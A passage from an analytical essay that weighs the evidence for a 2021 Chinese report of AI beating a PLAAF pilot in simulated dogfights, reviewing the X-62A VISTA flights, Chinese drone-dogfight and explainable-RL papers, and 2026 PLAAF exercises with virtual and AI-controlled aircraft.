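A later Chinese contest, the air force's first "Tianxing Cup", resembled AlphaDogfight more closely. It was one of 14 main challenges that CSET, the Georgetown centre that publishes the newsletter, found in PLA notices from 2023 and 2024. Algorithms fought each other one against one at short and medium range, a broader task than AlphaDogfight's gun fights. The cup attracted 306 teams, compared with AlphaDogfight's eight, though DARPA had selected those eight from a larger number of proposals. CSET's summary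 mentions no match against a human pilot, so the cup is better evidence of how many Chinese teams were working on the problem than of how good their programs were.

### Why a duel is not enough

AlphaDogfight resembles the first Golden Helmet contest, held in 2011. In both, a competitor who fled until time ran out earned a draw. By 2021 the PLAAF had moved well beyond such duels, adding missions, early-warning and jamming aircraft, and fights of four against two.

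Much of the work in such a fight comes before any dogfight. A pilot has to find the enemy despite the jamming and decide which contact is the most dangerous, while Falco never had to search for anything. Falco's gun also did damage instantly, whereas a missile fired from far away may take a long time to arrive, so the pilot must decide whether to keep guiding it or turn away from an incoming one.

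The objectives also differ. A defender that shot down a decoy while the bombers reached their target would get full marks in AlphaDogfight but fail its mission in Golden Helmet. With several aircraft on each side, a program would also have to divide targets with its wingmen, perhaps without a working radio. AI may be able to learn these tasks, but winning a duel is weak evidence that it has.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

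The US Air Force and DARPA moved the work from simulation to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 rebuilt for research, with pilots aboard who can take over. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* lists two of AlphaDogfight's competitors, Lockheed Martin and EpiSci, among the partners. The aircraft flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023, three years after Banger's defeat. By the following May it had made only about two dozen similar flights, according to Fortune (2024), but some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

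On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, rode in the front seat of the X-62A while AI flew it. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. Sandboxx's *The Air Force's dogfighting AI is already roughly equal in skill* reports Kendall's view that the AI was about as good as some very experienced F-16 pilots. That is more modest than a 5–0 score would suggest, perhaps because some of Falco's advantage came from the simulator. Kendall was hardly neutral, since his service was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft with AI, but that would have been a reason to overstate the AI's skill.

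The X-62A's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told Fortune that until an AI flies, "it's all guesswork". The team feeds data from each flight back into the simulator to improve the simulation and the AI. Fortune saw no indication in 2024 that China had tested outside a simulator, although Chinese researchers have reported a flight test.

In 2026 the American tests began to address the objection about perfect information. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that in April, AI agents aboard the X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights using an infrared sensor, which detects an aircraft by its heat. The AI therefore had to work with real sensor data, including its errors. But the target described was a T-38 training jet, and steering into position to attack one is easier than beating a fighter that fights back. The next step in the aircraft's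 upgrade is a new radar. Stickney's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* reports that Lockheed's AI also practised evading missiles aboard the X-62A in February.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was also flying an ordinary F-16 in Florida, fitted with an added control kit and carrying a pilot who can switch the AI off. The next aim is combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI would perform in such combat and how far pilots could trust it.

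The X-62A will continue alongside these aircraft. In October 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that the US Air Force had received more than 30 proposals for research flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, although it had planned to choose only three.

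## Do later Chinese tests make the 2021 claim more credible?

Later Chinese work makes the claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Chinese institutes have since built programs that fight well at close range, one of them in a real aircraft, and in November 2026 PLA Daily described AI opponents taking part in PLAAF exercises. But nothing links this work to the AI opponent that Fang Guoyu fought, and no fighter pilot lost to AI while flying a fighter in any of the tests.

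### Faster learning in a simulator

In December 2021, half a year after the story about Fang, researchers at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a PLA institute in Sichuan, submitted a paper about a program that had learned to dogfight. *Intelligent air combat decision making and simulation based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes fights between a simulated drone and a simulated jet fighter. According to Chen, in *Chinese AI team claims big win in battle to teach dogfights*, the drone won most of its encounters after 800,000 training simulations. Chen mentions no human pilot, and a person could not have flown that many training fights.

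The result drew attention because of how quickly the Chinese program learned. Heron Systems' program Falco had gone through 5,000 times as many rounds of training, 4 billion in all, before it won AlphaDogfight, but the two counts probably use different units. Heron most likely counted single moments, at about ten a second, so a one-minute fight would contain 600 of them and a five-minute fight 3,000. If so, Falco trained on between about 1.3 million and 6.7 million fights, roughly two to eight times as many as the Chinese program. Falco also had to beat a human and seven rival teams' programs. The Chinese program won "most" of its fights against a simulated jet, which means little without knowing how well that jet flew.

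A pilot flying ten fights a day would need about 219 years to fly even 800,000, so this kind of learning alone can't explain how the AI used Fang's own tactic against him in the next session.

The paper's references lend some support to the simpler explanation, a library of stored manoeuvres. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2008 Chinese paper on a manoeuvre library for close-in air combat, so the idea was already 13 years old when Fang lost.

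### A real fight between two drones

The same institute then put AI into a real aircraft. *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reported a dogfight between two small fixed-wing drones. An AI running on an onboard computer flew one, and a person on the ground flew the other by remote control.

The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes the fight. The human moved first, but the AI countered and settled in behind the human's drone. The human then dived, hoping that the AI would follow and hit the ground, but the AI waited for the other drone to pull up. The human also tried and failed to escape with a rolling scissors, a sudden slowing and change of course meant to make a pursuer overshoot. After about 90 seconds, the team stopped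 the fight because the human couldn't shake off the AI.

This is the strongest of the Chinese research results because it was a real flight against a real human opponent. But the human wasn't in a fighter. They flew from the ground, without the feel of the aircraft or the view from a cockpit, and the newspaper doesn't indicate whether they had ever flown a fighter. It mentions no weapons, even simulated ones, so the AI won by holding its position rather than by shooting anything down. The AI used data from sensors on board "or from the ground". If a ground station sent it the other drone's exact position, it had much the same advantage as Falco.

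It was also only one fight, which reveals very little about the AI's win rate, and the researchers chose which flight to publish.

The computer was an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small module that let the AI make 1,000 decisions a second. That is about 100 times as many as Falco made, but it probably wasn't much of an advantage, since an aircraft can't change direction that often.

The flight is more impressive as engineering than Fang's AI opponent, which existed only in a simulator. In real flight, wind and sensor errors don't follow a simulator's equations, computing power on board is limited, and a mistake can destroy the aircraft. An institute that could do this by 2022 could presumably also have built a competent simulator opponent, and other Chinese institutes may have been able to do so a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2022, two months before AI flew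 the X-62A, the American research F-16, in combat drills against computer-generated targets, though the Americans were using a full-sized fighter.

The team made larger claims that a fight between small drones can't support. It said the AI could fly almost any Chinese fighter because its decisions did not depend on a particular aircraft's hardware. A program that decides where to go may well work on other aircraft, but each type still needs its own controls to carry out those decisions, and a heavy jet can't turn like a small drone. Unlike DARPA's Colonel Javorsek, the team also predicted that dogfights would remain common, with stealth and jamming pushing 25 to 40% of future air combat to close range.

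The AI learned on a large computer on the ground. According to the South China Morning Post, the team was working on a successor that could learn during a flight. Fang's AI opponent didn't need that ability, because its developers could update it between sessions. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2021 Chinese book on the technology of intelligent opponents for air-combat training, which was the purpose of Fang's simulator. The book is modest evidence, but it is more directly relevant to the claim than a drone flight is.

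### Predicting a manoeuvre from the tail

In March 2025, The Star's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win* presented a December 2024 study as a defeat for human pilots, but no human pilot appears to have taken part. Lin Zhiwei and colleagues at the Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering, which belongs to the arms manufacturer Norinco, published the study in the *Journal of Gun Launch & Control*. They presented their system as an aid to aiming weapons, not as an AI pilot.

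A gunner has to aim at the place where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Most systems estimate this by extending the aircraft's recent path, which works badly once the pilot turns. If the aircraft accelerates sideways at $a$, the estimate is wrong after $t$ seconds by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

For a turn at 6 g, or about 59 metres per second squared, that is roughly 30 metres after one second.

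Lin's team looked for an earlier sign in the movement of control surfaces such as the rudder and elevators. A pilot moves these to turn or climb, which rotates the aircraft before its path bends. An infrared camera films the surfaces, and a modified version of YOLOv8, a neural network that finds objects in images, detects their movements. A second network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) model, uses the sequence of movements to predict where the aircraft will go.

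The team tested this on simulated F-15 flights. In one, the aircraft released weapons at low altitude and climbed sharply, and in another it swerved and dived to avoid fire. The prediction error was less than two metres, about a tenth of the error with older methods.

It's doubtful that the camera could see enough at long range. The team names a Chinese sensor with a resolution of 0.375 milliradians at 8 kilometres. At that distance, this angle covers

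$$8{,}000 \text{ m} \times 0.000375 = 3 \text{ m}$$

The F-15's rudder is about 1.5 metres long and its elevator about two metres. If the figure is the angle covered by one pixel, the whole rudder would fit within half a pixel, and the camera would have little chance of seeing it tilt. At 400 metres the rudder would be ten pixels long, giving the camera a better chance of seeing it move. An enemy could also blind the camera with a laser. Even a working camera could only detect a manoeuvre that has already begun, so a pilot could still change course while the shell is in the air.

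The study therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence that AI beat Fang, but it does point to a way a simulator could have made the fights unfair. A simulator's software registers every movement of the stick, so it doesn't need a camera to track the pilot's control inputs. If the AI opponent received that data, it could have reacted before Fang's aircraft had visibly started to turn.

### AI that explains its decisions

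A pilot who loses to a program in training will want to know why it flew as it did. Reinforcement learning produces a trained network but no explanation for its maneuvers. Researchers call this the black-box problem.

In *Decision-making method for air combat maneuver based on explainable reinforcement learning* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an tried to infer the intention behind each manoeuvre. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates the probabilities of something it can't observe directly as new observations come in. For example, a hard turn might be an escape or the start of an attack, and the next few seconds of flight make one more likely. The method also scores how important each decision was. The team used these findings to change the program's rewards and training, then tested the result in simulation.

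This is probably the work behind Chen's article *Breaking the black box*, which announced that China had overcome a problem that had baffled militaries for years. That is a strong claim to base on simulations. Chen also acknowledged that American test pilots had already flown a real fighter with dogfighting AI aboard while China was still flying drones against each other.

In a follow-up, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat*, added a way to measure which pieces of information led to a decision. One of its co-authors works at the Norinco institute that did the infrared study. The method uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was designed to divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the program's inputs, such as distance or speed. The share of input $i$ is

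$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is how strongly the program favours the decision when it has only the inputs in $S$. In plain terms, the formula adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much difference input $i$ makes.

Suppose a program scores a hard turn at 0 with no information, 0.2 given only the distance to the enemy, 0.4 given only the enemy's direction, and 1 given both. Distance adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. Direction's share is the remaining 0.6. An instructor could then tell the pilot that the program turned mainly because of the enemy's direction.

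This matters for training because a program can win for reasons that wouldn't help pilots in a real fight. Pilots could try a winning move themselves if the analysis showed that it depended on distance and angle, but they would know not to copy one that depended on the enemy's exact speed, which a jammed radar couldn't supply.

Xiong and colleagues tested their explanations by changing the program's inputs in simulation. Such tests can show whether an explanation matches the program's behaviour, but not whether pilots understand the explanation or fly better afterwards.

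### Virtual aircraft in the 2026 exercises

By 2026 the PLAAF was combining simulated and real aircraft in exercises. Liang reported on 10 August that pilots on the ground could fly virtual J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters in the same battle as pilots in the air. State television called these aircraft and their operators "virtual forces". Because people flew the virtual fighters, any victory by one of them would be a human pilot's.

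Eight days later, PLA Daily's *空中对抗，飞来“数字战机”* described four real fighters facing four "digital fighters" in training that ran through day and night. People flew the digital aircraft too, so this was not a fight against AI. Two of the pilots belonged to another unit and took part remotely. The real fighters "hit" one digital opponent at a critical moment, and the pilots on the digital side tried several new tactics. A technician then sent the simulator data to the flying group for review.

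A pilot in the air can't see a virtual aircraft through the canopy, so it presumably appears on the cockpit displays. This setup would suit combat beyond visual range much better than the close-range fights Fang probably flew.

Zhang Junshe, the Chinese expert who thought that data from this training could support AI pilots, told Liang that the data could take them from "rule-driven to data-driven models". Zhang added that AI virtual aircraft "could also be introduced" into training. This is slightly at odds with the 2021 story, in which an AI opponent was already learning from pilots' data. Zhang may have meant only exercises with real aircraft, or may not have known what individual brigades had in their simulators.

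On 11 November, the air force's anniversary, PLA Daily reported that AI was now taking part in such exercises. Its article, *虚实一体 数智赋能*, distinguishes "virtual troops", which pilots fly from networked simulators, from "digital troops" (数兵), which AI controls. The AI learns from large amounts of data on air combat and electronic warfare and develops new tactics by itself. The PLAAF hasn't fought a war for decades, so most of this data must come from exercises. Software calculates the effects of jamming, keeps track of weapons, determines who has hit whom and produces a report afterwards.

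This account is the closest later evidence for the 2021 claim. The AI again serves as an opponent for PLAAF pilots and produces new tactics, and this time it takes part in exercises with real aircraft. The air force is also writing rules for how its AI models should be trained, tested and updated, which suggests an actual programme and not just a demonstration for reporters. But the account comes from the newspaper that published the original story, gives no win rates and doesn't mention Fang's brigade.

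An unnamed pilot told PLA Daily that the AI opponents have no habits of thought and no g-limits, and can keep attacking in waves from several directions. The claim about habits is questionable, because a program that learns from Chinese pilots may pick up theirs. The lack of g-limits could make the training less realistic, because a human in an F-16 can't fly like that, although it would be good practice against some future drone. Guy Snodgrass raised much the same objection in 2021.

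### From opponent to wingman

The PLAAF also wants AI to support its own pilots. China displayed wingman drones and air-superiority drones at its September 2025 parade, and CASI reported in June 2026 that an operational PLAAF brigade had probably tested crewed fighters together with drones.

According to Asia Times, an earlier CASI report by John Chen and Emilie Stuart, from April 2025, found that Chinese teaming of crewed and uncrewed aircraft was still rudimentary and relied on basic coordination without autonomy. Chen and Stuart cited PLA analysts who worried about vulnerable data links and confusion over who was in command. They also blamed centralised command and heavy scripting, habits that the PLAAF set up Golden Helmet to break. The brigade's probable test came to light a year later, and the technology may have improved in between. But a drone can accompany a fighter under remote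 control or on a fixed route, so flying the two together doesn't show that the drone could win a dogfight.
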